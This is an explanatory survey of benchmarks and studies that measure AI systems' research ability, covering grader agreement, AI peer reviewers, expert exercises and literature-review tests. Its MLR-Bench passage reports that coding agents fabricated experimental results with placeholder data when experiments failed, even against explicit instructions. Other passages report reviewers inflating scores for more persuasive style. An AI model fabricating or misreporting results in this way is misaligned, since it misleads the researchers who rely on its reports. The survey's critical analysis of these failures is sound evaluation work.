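Grades in research are often lopsided, so two graders can agree often by chance alone. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Those figures imply about 80% agreement by chance, which is high because the scientists considered most criticisms correct.

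Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic that is less sensitive when most grades are the same, and it was 0.82. The two statistics are compatible because most criticisms were correct, which kept overall agreement high, even though the scientists were much less consistent about which ones were wrong. They agreed even less often about how significant a criticism was, with an AC1 of only 0.44.

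Other studies compare automated judges with people. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three AI models marked the same 4,052 rubric items for financial research reports. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with the majority view of human graders on which of two research plans was better.

| Source | What the graders decided | Graders compared | Agreement | Kappa |
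|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a criticism is correct | Two scientists | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| Kim and colleagues | How significant a criticism is | Two scientists | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Whether a report meets a rubric item | Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Whether a report meets a rubric item | AI judge and analyst | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists* | Which of two plans is better | GPT-5 and human majority | 75.3% | 0.44 |
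| *Training AI Co-Scientists* | Which of two plans is better | Gemini 2.5 Pro and human majority | 73.9% | 0.27 |

On the financial reports, an AI judge agreed with an analyst slightly more often than two analysts agreed with each other. *DeepSurvey* (2026) found a similar result for literature surveys. Replacing one of the human experts with an AI judge lowered agreement, measured by a version of kappa for groups, only from 0.66 to 0.64. AI judges seem to be reasonable substitutes for a human grader on tasks like these. But *FinResearchBench II* uses agreement among its AI models to decide which rubric items to keep, which could remove items that matter but are hard to judge.

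GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority almost equally often, but GPT-5's kappa was much higher. Chance agreement, calculated from the agreement rates and kappas, was about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, so more of Gemini's agreement probably came from favouring the side that usually won.

Agreement figures also depend on what counts as agreeing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw an AI judge's scores and reasoning and called 97.5% of them reasonable. That figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because someone who sees a plausible score first may accept it even if they would have given a different one.

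### Two committees, the same papers

The best-known test of peer review took place in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, when the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed on 43 of them. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22, about half of each committee's total.

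*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The results were nearly the same. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. They disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, while committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Kappa for 2021 was therefore about 0.34, and for 2014 it was about 0.33.

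The committees had marked some of the disputed papers as borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreements, disagreement fell to 16.0%. But the committees did no better at agreeing on the best papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, and they agreed on only three.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness, opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. They also warned against making consistency the goal, since two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

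Noise in peer review makes acceptance weak evidence that an AI system can do research. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted five papers that each had this chance, and the decisions were independent, the probability of at least one acceptance would be 55%.

"Human-level" reviewing is also a low bar. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* describes the automated reviewer that Sakana AI built for its AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. On equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the reviewer predicted the real decision about 65% of the time, compared with about 66% for humans and 50% for guessing.

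### Mistakes of automated judges and AI reviewers

AI reviewers can write useful criticism. Kim and colleagues measured the share of each reviewer's points that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The share was 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised.

But the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best humans. 86.2% of GPT-5.2's points were correct, compared with 92.3% for the best-rated humans. Scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including not knowing a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and treating minor problems as serious. Different AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so three AI reviewers provide much less independent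 checking than three people.

AI reviewers' overall scores look less reliable than their individual criticisms. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and generated additional AI reviews for 60 of the papers. The average score was 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from humans. AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, but 0.49 with each other. An AI reviewer can apparently find real faults without being able to judge how much they should count against the paper.

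Style can influence these scores too. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI model each paper's source file and AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper without changing the scientific content. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. An agent trained on such scores could learn to write more persuasively without doing better research. *ResearchClawBench* found a large gap between presentation and substance for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which scored 76.4 for professionalism but only 21.5 on the scientific rubric.

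Automated judges can also favour longer answers, which is why the chat benchmark AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for length. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work or that of a closely related model, is harder to establish. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade experiments by Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude judge gave significantly higher scores than the Gemini judge. This may have been self-preference, but a judge that scored all work generously would have produced the same result.

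### Checking the work behind the paper

Chen and colleagues also found that agents fabricated results, which is a more serious problem. MLR-Bench has 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops, and Claude Code had to run the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In a case that the researchers traced through the logs, the agent could not get its experiment to run and generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when explicitly told not to fabricate anything.

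Someone who reads only the paper can miss this. The human reviewers caught some suspicious numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5, but the automated judge, which could also inspect the code and logs, caught more. It gave the work an average of 3.73 out of 10 for soundness, while the humans gave 4.42.

The often-quoted 80% figure comes from only these ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to over 90%. The model also dates from early 2025, but Lee and colleagues still found fabricated claims of completed work in papers by much newer agents.

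Inspecting the evidence helps most when the judge has narrow questions to answer. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to assess AI-written papers without knowing which agent had written them, then compared their criticisms with the automated judge's verdicts. The judge matched the experts every time on whether the papers had met the goals set in advance. Among criticisms the rubric covered, it matched 80% of those about weaknesses the experts would raise as reviewers and 69% of those about scientific quality and impact. Because the comparison started from the experts' criticisms, it would reveal a lenient judge more readily than a harsh one.

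Splitting a rubric into narrower items does not always help. In *DEER* (2025), which tests AI-written expert reports, it lowered the correlation between automated and human scores. The correlation recovered, and reached its highest level, only when the judges also received expert guidance on what to look for in each task. Even a narrow question such as "Is the control group appropriate?" takes a lot of knowledge about the field to answer.

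Repeated grading can reduce random mistakes, which are especially harmful when a submission must pass every item. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that a submission satisfies, a flawless submission has only a 45% chance of passing all 40. Lee and colleagues grade everything four times and count an item as passed if it passes at least three times. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the same 2% rate, the flawless submission's chance would rise to 91%.

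A grader's overall results need to be checked for consistency, as well as its ratings of individual items. In a test that graded each submission four times, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an item the same rating all four times more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Yet its overall grade stayed the same for only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra, because its changes more often affected items that decided whether a submission passed.

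Voting can't correct a mistake that appears in every grading. In Lee and colleagues' study, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, but the automated judge confidently gave the paper credit because it contained detailed comparisons with earlier methods. Grading the paper again would probably have produced the same mistake. Adding a different model may not help either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, the majority vote of three AI judges matched the human majority on 69.2% of the pairs, less often than GPT-5 did alone.

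## Short expert exercises drawn from research

Whole research projects take a long time to run and grade, so many tests use exercises that a model can answer in one sitting. Experts take one piece of research work, such as checking an equation or criticising an experiment, supply the background, and write an answer key or a rubric. This makes it practical to test a model on hundreds of tasks, but the experts have already defined the problem and usually selected the relevant information.

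### Four exercises from AI research

AAAR-1.0, which Lou and colleagues first released in 2024, is an early example. It has four exercises from AI research.

| Exercise | What the model had to do | How it was scored | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation inference | Say whether an equation fits the surrounding paper | F1 against the known answer | 48.0% (o3-mini) |
| Experiment design | Read the start of a paper and list the experiments to run | F1 against the paper's own experiments | 30.2% (o3-mini) |
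| Paper weaknesses | List the faults of a draft | Similarity in meaning to human reviewers' criticisms | 48.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Review critique | Find the unreliable sentences in human reviews | F1 against experts' labels | 22.0% (Claude Opus) |

F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

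To test equation inference, Lou and colleagues took 1,049 equations from published papers and had GPT-4 write three wrong versions of each. A model that labels every equation correct has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%, which gives an F1 of 40%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only slightly higher, and about two-thirds of the equations it labeled correct were wrong.

The low scores for experiment design are harder to interpret, because a good experiment that wasn't in the paper counted as a mistake. Three experts reviewed the extra experiments that o1-preview, another OpenAI model, had proposed for 15 papers, and rated about 36% of them necessary to support the paper's main claim.

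Models did better at explaining experiments that someone else had chosen. Human annotators accepted 76% of o1-preview's explanations of why researchers had run an experiment. That figure isn't on the same scale as the design score, but much newer tests show a similar contrast.

The newest model with published scores is o3-mini, from January 2025, and at least one of the findings is out of date. Lou and colleagues found the models' criticisms of papers so vague that many could have applied to any paper. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 study, scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms more favourably overall than those of the best human reviewers. Running AAAR-1.0 on current models wouldn't reliably show how much has changed, because its papers and reviews have been public for years and newer models may have trained on them.

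### From exam questions to research scenarios

These exercises are often compared with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right despite having web access and spending over half an hour per question, while experts got 65%. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

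Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that such scores are good evidence of research ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, they group GPQA with Humanity's Last Exam, another set of expert-written questions, and compare mastering either to getting straight A's, which doesn't make someone a great researcher.

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation is based on real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts divided the projects into 43 recurring scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, but on these questions it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology, and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics.

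The drop could mean that GPT-5 lacked an ability that research requires, or only that the questions were harder. GPT-5's scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but human scores on both tests could. If chemists who did well on GPQA also fell to 60% on the scenarios, the questions would be harder for everyone.

Song and colleagues' questions are probably harder than those in GPQA Diamond, which excludes any question that either expert got wrong. Some of their scenarios can't realistically be handled by experts without software, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal compound from its structure alone. Guessing also helps more on GPQA, where every question has four options, than on the scenario questions that require a short answer. If GPT-5 guessed at random on the GPQA questions it couldn't solve, its score of 86% means it solved about 81%.

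But there also seem to be real gaps that the average doesn't show. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients for making it, but only 0.23, or about seven out of 31, on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond in a magnetic field. Chemists learn to read such spectra as students. Song and colleagues think that many of the hardest scenarios need specialised software, so the gap might narrow if models had the right tools.

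They also tested models on eight projects in which a model proposed an answer, received feedback from a simulator or another program, and tried again. Models that did poorly on questions about metal compounds still found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions. Models that were good at single steps of retrosynthesis often produced invalid routes when they had to combine several steps, and the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. A model's scenario score is therefore weak evidence of whether it will succeed at a project.

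### Olympiad problems and research subtasks

FrontierScience, a benchmark OpenAI released in December 2025, includes both exam problems and research tasks. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the 100 short-answer problems in its Olympiad part. Scientists ranging from doctoral students to professors wrote the 60 tasks in its Research part, each meant to resemble a step in a real project. GPT-5 grades the research answers against a 10-point rubric, and an answer with at least seven points counts as correct.

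At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad half and 25% on the Research half. The two halves differ in how much specialist knowledge they require, so the 52-point gap may not be due only to the difference between passing exams and doing research.

OpenAI's sample research problem is about phthalocyanines, a family of dye molecules. Solvers must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects the molecules and what method of synthesis makes the change possible. To earn one of the points, they must describe a specific reaction, which the prompt doesn't mention, and how the size of the accompanying metal ions influences it. A chemist could reason well about the electrons in these molecules and still lose that point by not knowing the reaction.

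The launch scores are also low partly because OpenAI discarded some tasks that its own models could solve. They are a year old, and scores on expert-written questions have risen fast. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with exact answers.

### Requests from working biologists

For LifeSciBench, 173 scientists with PhD-level training and experience in the biotech or pharmaceutical industry wrote 750 tasks, phrased as requests to a knowledgeable colleague. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) sorts the tasks into seven workflows: handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients), and communication. Just over half the tasks include files such as images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences.

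*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, tested five models, including GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences. The models could search the web but could not ask questions or revise their answers after feedback. The grading rubrics have 25 items on average, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Average share of points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
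| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.5 earned just over half the points but passed only about a quarter of the tasks. FrontierScience's Research half has the same 70% pass mark, so although GPT-5.2 scored 25% there, many of its failed answers may also have been half right.

A partly correct answer may help a scientist who wants an overview of the evidence, but a DNA sequence with one wrong letter can ruin an experiment. GPT-Rosalind passed only 24.0% of the tasks that required an exact sequence or structure and 14.8% of those that required a number, compared with 57.7% of the translation tasks. It also did worse on tasks with attached files or links, passing 28.1% of them compared with 45.1% of the text-only tasks.

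A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks and judged the work realistic in 98.3% of their ratings. They didn't attempt the tasks, so it is unclear how many a good scientist would pass in one sitting. Liu and colleagues also describe comparing the automated grades with experts' grades, but they don't report the results.

In November 2026 OpenAI added BioBasicsBench, which has 100 tasks on the routine work of a wet lab, where people run experiments on biological samples. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Raw results include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, so an agent that reads published figures well may still misread a biologist's everyday data.

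### A sample exercise and the choices it removes

One LifeSciBench task concerns a possible Alzheimer's drug, an antibody that blocks an immune receptor called PILRA. Genetic studies suggest that a weaker form of the receptor protects people from the disease. The antibody doesn't bind to the mouse version, so researchers put human microglia, the brain's immune cells, into mice bred to develop Alzheimer's-like plaques. With the receptor blocked, the human cells moved towards the plaques more readily and brain inflammation fell. The task is to judge whether this is enough evidence from living animals to support the drug, and to identify the mouse experiment's main limitations.

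The prompt identifies the mice by strain name, and to answer well, the model has to know that this strain lacks a working immune system. The experiment therefore can't show how the antibody would affect immune cells outside the brain, where PILRA helps restrain inflammation. It also can't show whether those cells would bind so much of the antibody that too little would reach the brain.

The rubric gives far more points for this reasoning than for the verdict. Saying that the evidence is insufficient earns five of the 72 points, while four of the limitations are worth nine points each. An answer that missed three of those four but got everything else right would score 62.5% and fail.

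Before the model sees the problem, though, someone has chosen PILRA as a target, picked the mouse, waited for the plaques to form, and stopped to ask whether the results were good enough. The request for limitations is also a hint that there are some to find. No new results follow that could prove the model's answer wrong, and the model never has to decide whether to abandon a drug after years of work.

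These choices are hard to turn into exercises. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that designing the best experiment is hard both to do and to verify.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tried to test one of the missing choices, which experiment to run next. They built 20 tasks from the records of real laboratories. An agent receives everything the laboratory had when it made a decision and has to commit to a next step. An automated or human grader can then compare that step with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

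GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required identifying something, but 21% on criteria that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The laboratory's decision may not be the best one, so some of the choices counted as failures may have been reasonable alternatives. Each agent attempted each task only once. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for AI developers and so benefits from showing a gap.

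Their most informative result came from adding hints to five decisions that every agent had got wrong. GPT-6 Astra got all five right when they gave it one more sentence that pointed to what mattered without stating the answer. In one task, about how a compound kills cells, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. When they told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, its score rose from four criteria out of 20 to 15.

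Five hand-picked decisions with one run each are a small sample, but they suggest that the model had the knowledge it needed and failed to apply it unprompted. The wording of an ordinary exercise can give the same kind of help. The Alzheimer's prompt directs the model to the weaknesses of the mouse experiment, so a good answer doesn't show that it would have questioned the experiment on its own.

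## Tests of literature review

In a literature review, the reviewer has to find the necessary background without being told in advance which papers matter, whereas in exercises such as the PILRA task, experts give the model the background it needs.

A literature review draws on five abilities. The biologist studying clover first has to find the papers on bees, traffic fumes and soil. The biologist then has to read them correctly, noticing, for example, that one experiment used diesel exhaust in a sealed chamber rather than a field. If another study found that fumes made no difference, the biologist has to weigh the two studies against each other. The biologist also has to see what is missing, such as an experiment that kept the soil the same at every distance. Finally, the biologist has to argue from all the evidence whether the road is worth spending a summer studying.

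Most tests reach only some of these abilities.

| Design | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in one recent paper | Finding a paper and reading it | Anything that requires comparing papers |
| Citation checks | Whether the sources support the text | Relevant papers that the review left out |
| Expert rubrics | Whether an answer makes the points experts expect | Good points that the experts did not list |
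| Expert preference votes | How useful an answer seems to a reader | Omissions that the reader does not notice |
| Comparison with a published review | Finding the same papers and facts as its authors | Good reviews that differ from the published one |
| Screening for medical reviews | Choosing relevant studies from a list | Studies missing from the list, and conflicts among those on it |

Rubrics and votes can reach conflicts and gaps in the evidence, but only if the experts think to look for them.

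### Questions answered in one recent paper

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions, to test how well AI systems find and read scientific papers. Experts wrote the questions about obscure findings in very recent papers. Each answer is in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally appears nowhere else in the literature. The researchers threw out any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source, so they could check whether a system had found the right paper as well as the right answer. Systems can reply that they don't have enough information.

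The researchers built an agent, PaperQA2, to do the task. It turns a question into keywords, searches for papers and splits them into passages. A language model then summarises the most promising passages in relation to the question and scores their relevance. The agent can search again or follow citations from papers it has found, and it writes its answer from the best summaries. It used an average of 14.5 papers per question.

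The human baseline came from nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. Each attempted some of the questions, had about a week, could use any online tools, and was paid $3 to $12 per question depending on performance.

PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly and the people answered 67.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the questions they chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the people 73.8%, a significant difference. On this test, only the second comparison supports the word "superhuman" in the paper's title. PaperQA2 declined to answer about 22% of the questions, while the people, judging by their two scores, declined about 8%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions, compared with 24% for the people. That caution would help a scientist who planned to act on the answers. But the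 people were told to get as many right as possible, which gave them a reason to guess.

Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 101 of the questions after finishing most of the engineering on PaperQA2, and the agent did about as well on these as on the other 147. They are therefore unlikely to have tuned it to particular questions.

In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, the models had a search tool containing all the papers in the LitQA2 dataset, which raised their scores sharply. Searching a collection that is certain to contain the answer is much easier than searching the whole literature. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) made the test harder by removing the answer options from 91 of the questions. GPT-5.4 then got only 17.6% right from memory, while OpenScholar-8B, an older and much smaller system that can search, got 34.1%. So even about two years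 after LitQA2 appeared, a strong model couldn't answer most of these questions without looking for the paper. The newest version, LitQA3, is part of *LABBench2* (2026) and has 168 questions of the same kind.

### Citation precision, recall and coverage

Suppose an agent writes a review on bees and roadside clover that makes 20 claims and contains 30 citations. The biologist looks up every source and finds that 24 of the citations support the sentence they appear in. Citation precision is the share of citations that do this:

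precision = 24 / 30 = 0.80

For 15 of the 20 claims, the cited sources support everything the claim says. Citation recall, which some benchmarks call claim coverage, is the share of claims with full support:

recall = 15 / 20 = 0.75

The biologist also has a list of 40 papers that a good review should cite, and the agent has cited 12 of them. Reference coverage is the share of expected papers that appear in the review:

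coverage = 12 / 40 = 0.30

Suppose the 12 papers all report that fumes keep bees away, and the 28 missing papers include several that found no effect when the soil was the same. The agent could raise precision and recall to 1.00 by correcting its six bad citations and finding support for its five weak claims, but the review would still present a disputed question as settled. Both measures depend only on what is in the review. Coverage shows that papers are missing, but it would also be 0.30 if the agent had chosen 12 papers that represented both sides fairly.

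*DRBench Pro* also assesses support and missing information separately. Its score for missing information has two parts: breadth (how many lines of research a report covers) and depth (how far it follows each one).

Benchmarks also define precision and recall differently. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) counts a citation as correct if it supports at least one claim in its sentence, and accepts support for a claim from citations in neighbouring sentences. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) also checks whether each citation is necessary, given the others. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is more lenient and instructs its judge to fail a citation only if the passage is almost unrelated to the statement. The same output could easily score 0.80 for precision on one benchmark and 0.60 on another.

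People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Skarlinski and colleagues used the AI system PaperQA2 to write articles about 240 human genes that had full Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from the two sets of articles without knowing which set each came from. Among statements with a citation, the source supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. But Wikipedia is an easier standard than a review by a specialist, and the experts did not check what either set of articles had left out.

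### Long answers and expert preferences

Asai and colleagues tested longer answers with ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Each question requires information from several papers. The researchers' own system, OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer from the best passages, criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks that claims have citations.

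For 100 of the computer science questions, pairs of experts searched the web and listed the key points a correct answer should contain, an average of 4.4 per question. These points make up 60% of the score, and general features such as length and use of citations make up the rest. For ten questions, two experts wrote separate rubrics. Scores from the two rubrics had an average correlation of 0.79, but only about 0.60 without the general features, so a system's score depends quite a lot on which expert wrote the rubric.

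Without search, GPT-4o scored 45.0 on these rubrics, almost the same as PaperQA2's 45.6. But its citation F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.1%, compared with 48.0% for PaperQA2, and it invented 78–90% of the papers it cited. A grader using only the rubrics would have missed this difference in citations. OpenScholar running on GPT-4o scored 57.7 for content and 39.5% for citations.

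Asai and colleagues also had sixteen scientists compare AI answers with human ones. Doctoral students and researchers with several years' experience wrote the human answers to 108 questions. They could use search engines but not AI, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. The scientists preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer 70% of the time, a version of OpenScholar running on a small open model 51% of the time, and GPT-4o alone just under a third of the time.

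The winning answers were also longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths of 706 and 1,447 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the human answers. The researchers attribute OpenScholar's advantage mainly to breadth and depth of information. This is plausible, since a longer answer has room for more, but a human writer with a full day might have provided the same breadth. The result therefore supports a comparison with an hour of human work. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and according to a Nature Asia press release (2026), the researchers say such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

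Preference votes can also work without a human answer. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers submit questions about recent work, read answers from two AI models side by side, and vote for the better one. The platform collected more than 20,000 votes in its first eight months. The questions are realistic because researchers chose to ask them, but people often ask because they don't know the literature. Someone new to a topic can judge whether an answer is clear and relevant, but may not notice that both answers omit the most important paper. The authors who grade shadow evaluations are much better able to notice such an omission, and they praised the agents' literature reviews.

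### Invented citations

Other language models invent references too, as GPT-4o did. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies found rates between 18% and 95%, depending on the model and the prompt. Letting a model look references up in a database consistently lowers the rate. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that none cited anything unless the prompt asked for it.

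These rates are for models working without a person to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the references that end up in research papers. The researchers tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases of publications. Some real references fail to match because of a garbled title or an obscure source, so the researchers took the failure rate before late 2022 as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as invented.

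| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social science and law papers) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most were spread over many papers, with a few in each, which suggests that authors accepted some AI suggestions without checking them. The method can't prove that AI produced any particular reference, but invented references were more common in fields where more of the writing showed signs of AI use.

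The usual checks missed most invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Even a rate of 0.39% per reference can affect many papers, since a paper may have 50 references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

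The published rates are far lower than the 78–90% for GPT-4o, probably because people write many of the references themselves, check some of the AI's, and use systems that can search. These published rates are not error rates for AI systems, and they leave out citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) identifies as a separate problem. A program can check whether a title exists by searching a database, but checking whether the paper supports the claim requires reading it.

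### A published review as the answer key

For DeepScholar-Bench, Patel and colleagues compared AI reviews with ones that scientists had already written. They used 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025 that conferences had accepted. Each system received a paper's abstract and had to write the paper's "related work" section, which describes earlier research. The systems could search only arXiv, and the researchers removed any results newer than the paper.

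An AI model then split the human-written section into essential facts and counted how many appeared in the new one. It also marked which of the human authors' references were important, so that a good review could not omit or replace them. Reference coverage is the share of these important references that a system cited. The table includes DeepScholar-ref, a simple system that the researchers built.

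| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage | Reference coverage | Essential facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 with search | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1 and Claude) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1 and Gemini) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

DeepScholar-ref did almost exactly what the agent in the clover example did. Nearly all of its citations supported the text, but it found less than a fifth of the important references. When Patel and colleagues gave those references directly to the GPT-4.1 and Claude version, the share of essential facts it included rose from 31% to 53%. Even with the right papers, it left out nearly half of what the human authors had thought essential.

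The systems also cited less prominent papers. Even for OpenAI Deep Research, the typical source had only about an eighth as many citations as the typical source in the human version. Models working from memory seem to have the opposite bias. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a study in which three models suggested references for machine-learning papers. The median citation count of the real papers they suggested was 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited.

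All of these systems date from the first half of 2025, but newer agents have also scored poorly against published reviews. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. The best agent, from OpenAI, found 20.9% of the papers in the surveys, or about 11 of 53 per survey. The best of three current agents tested later found 25.1%, and the agents improved their coverage mainly by listing more papers.

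One objection to this design is that the answer key may be in the models' training data. The surveys in TaxoBench had 354 citations each on average, so most models have probably trained on them. Agents can also find the key on the web, and in 119 of 504 runs they retrieved the survey itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that retrieving the survey doesn't itself change the coverage score, because a survey is not on its own list of expected papers. But an agent that opened the survey could have copied its references. Leaks of this kind would raise scores, so they can't explain why the scores are so low.

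To avoid contamination, Patel and colleagues plan to release new questions based on new papers every month. A later set has 200 papers and extends to physics, biology and economics. This works only if people test new models on the latest set, because a model from late 2026 may well have trained on papers from June 2025.

*Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* makes the other objection, that good reviews differ. Zhang and colleagues' own data support this. They asked two people to sort the papers from ten of the surveys into categories. On a measure of whether two schemes put the same papers together, the people scored only 22.9% against each other, while AI models scored 35.8% against the published surveys. On a second measure, which compares the chain of headings above each paper, the people scored 50.6% against each other and the models scored 28.2% against the surveys. So there is no single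 correct way to group the papers, although people seem to share ideas that the models lack about how to arrange a field.

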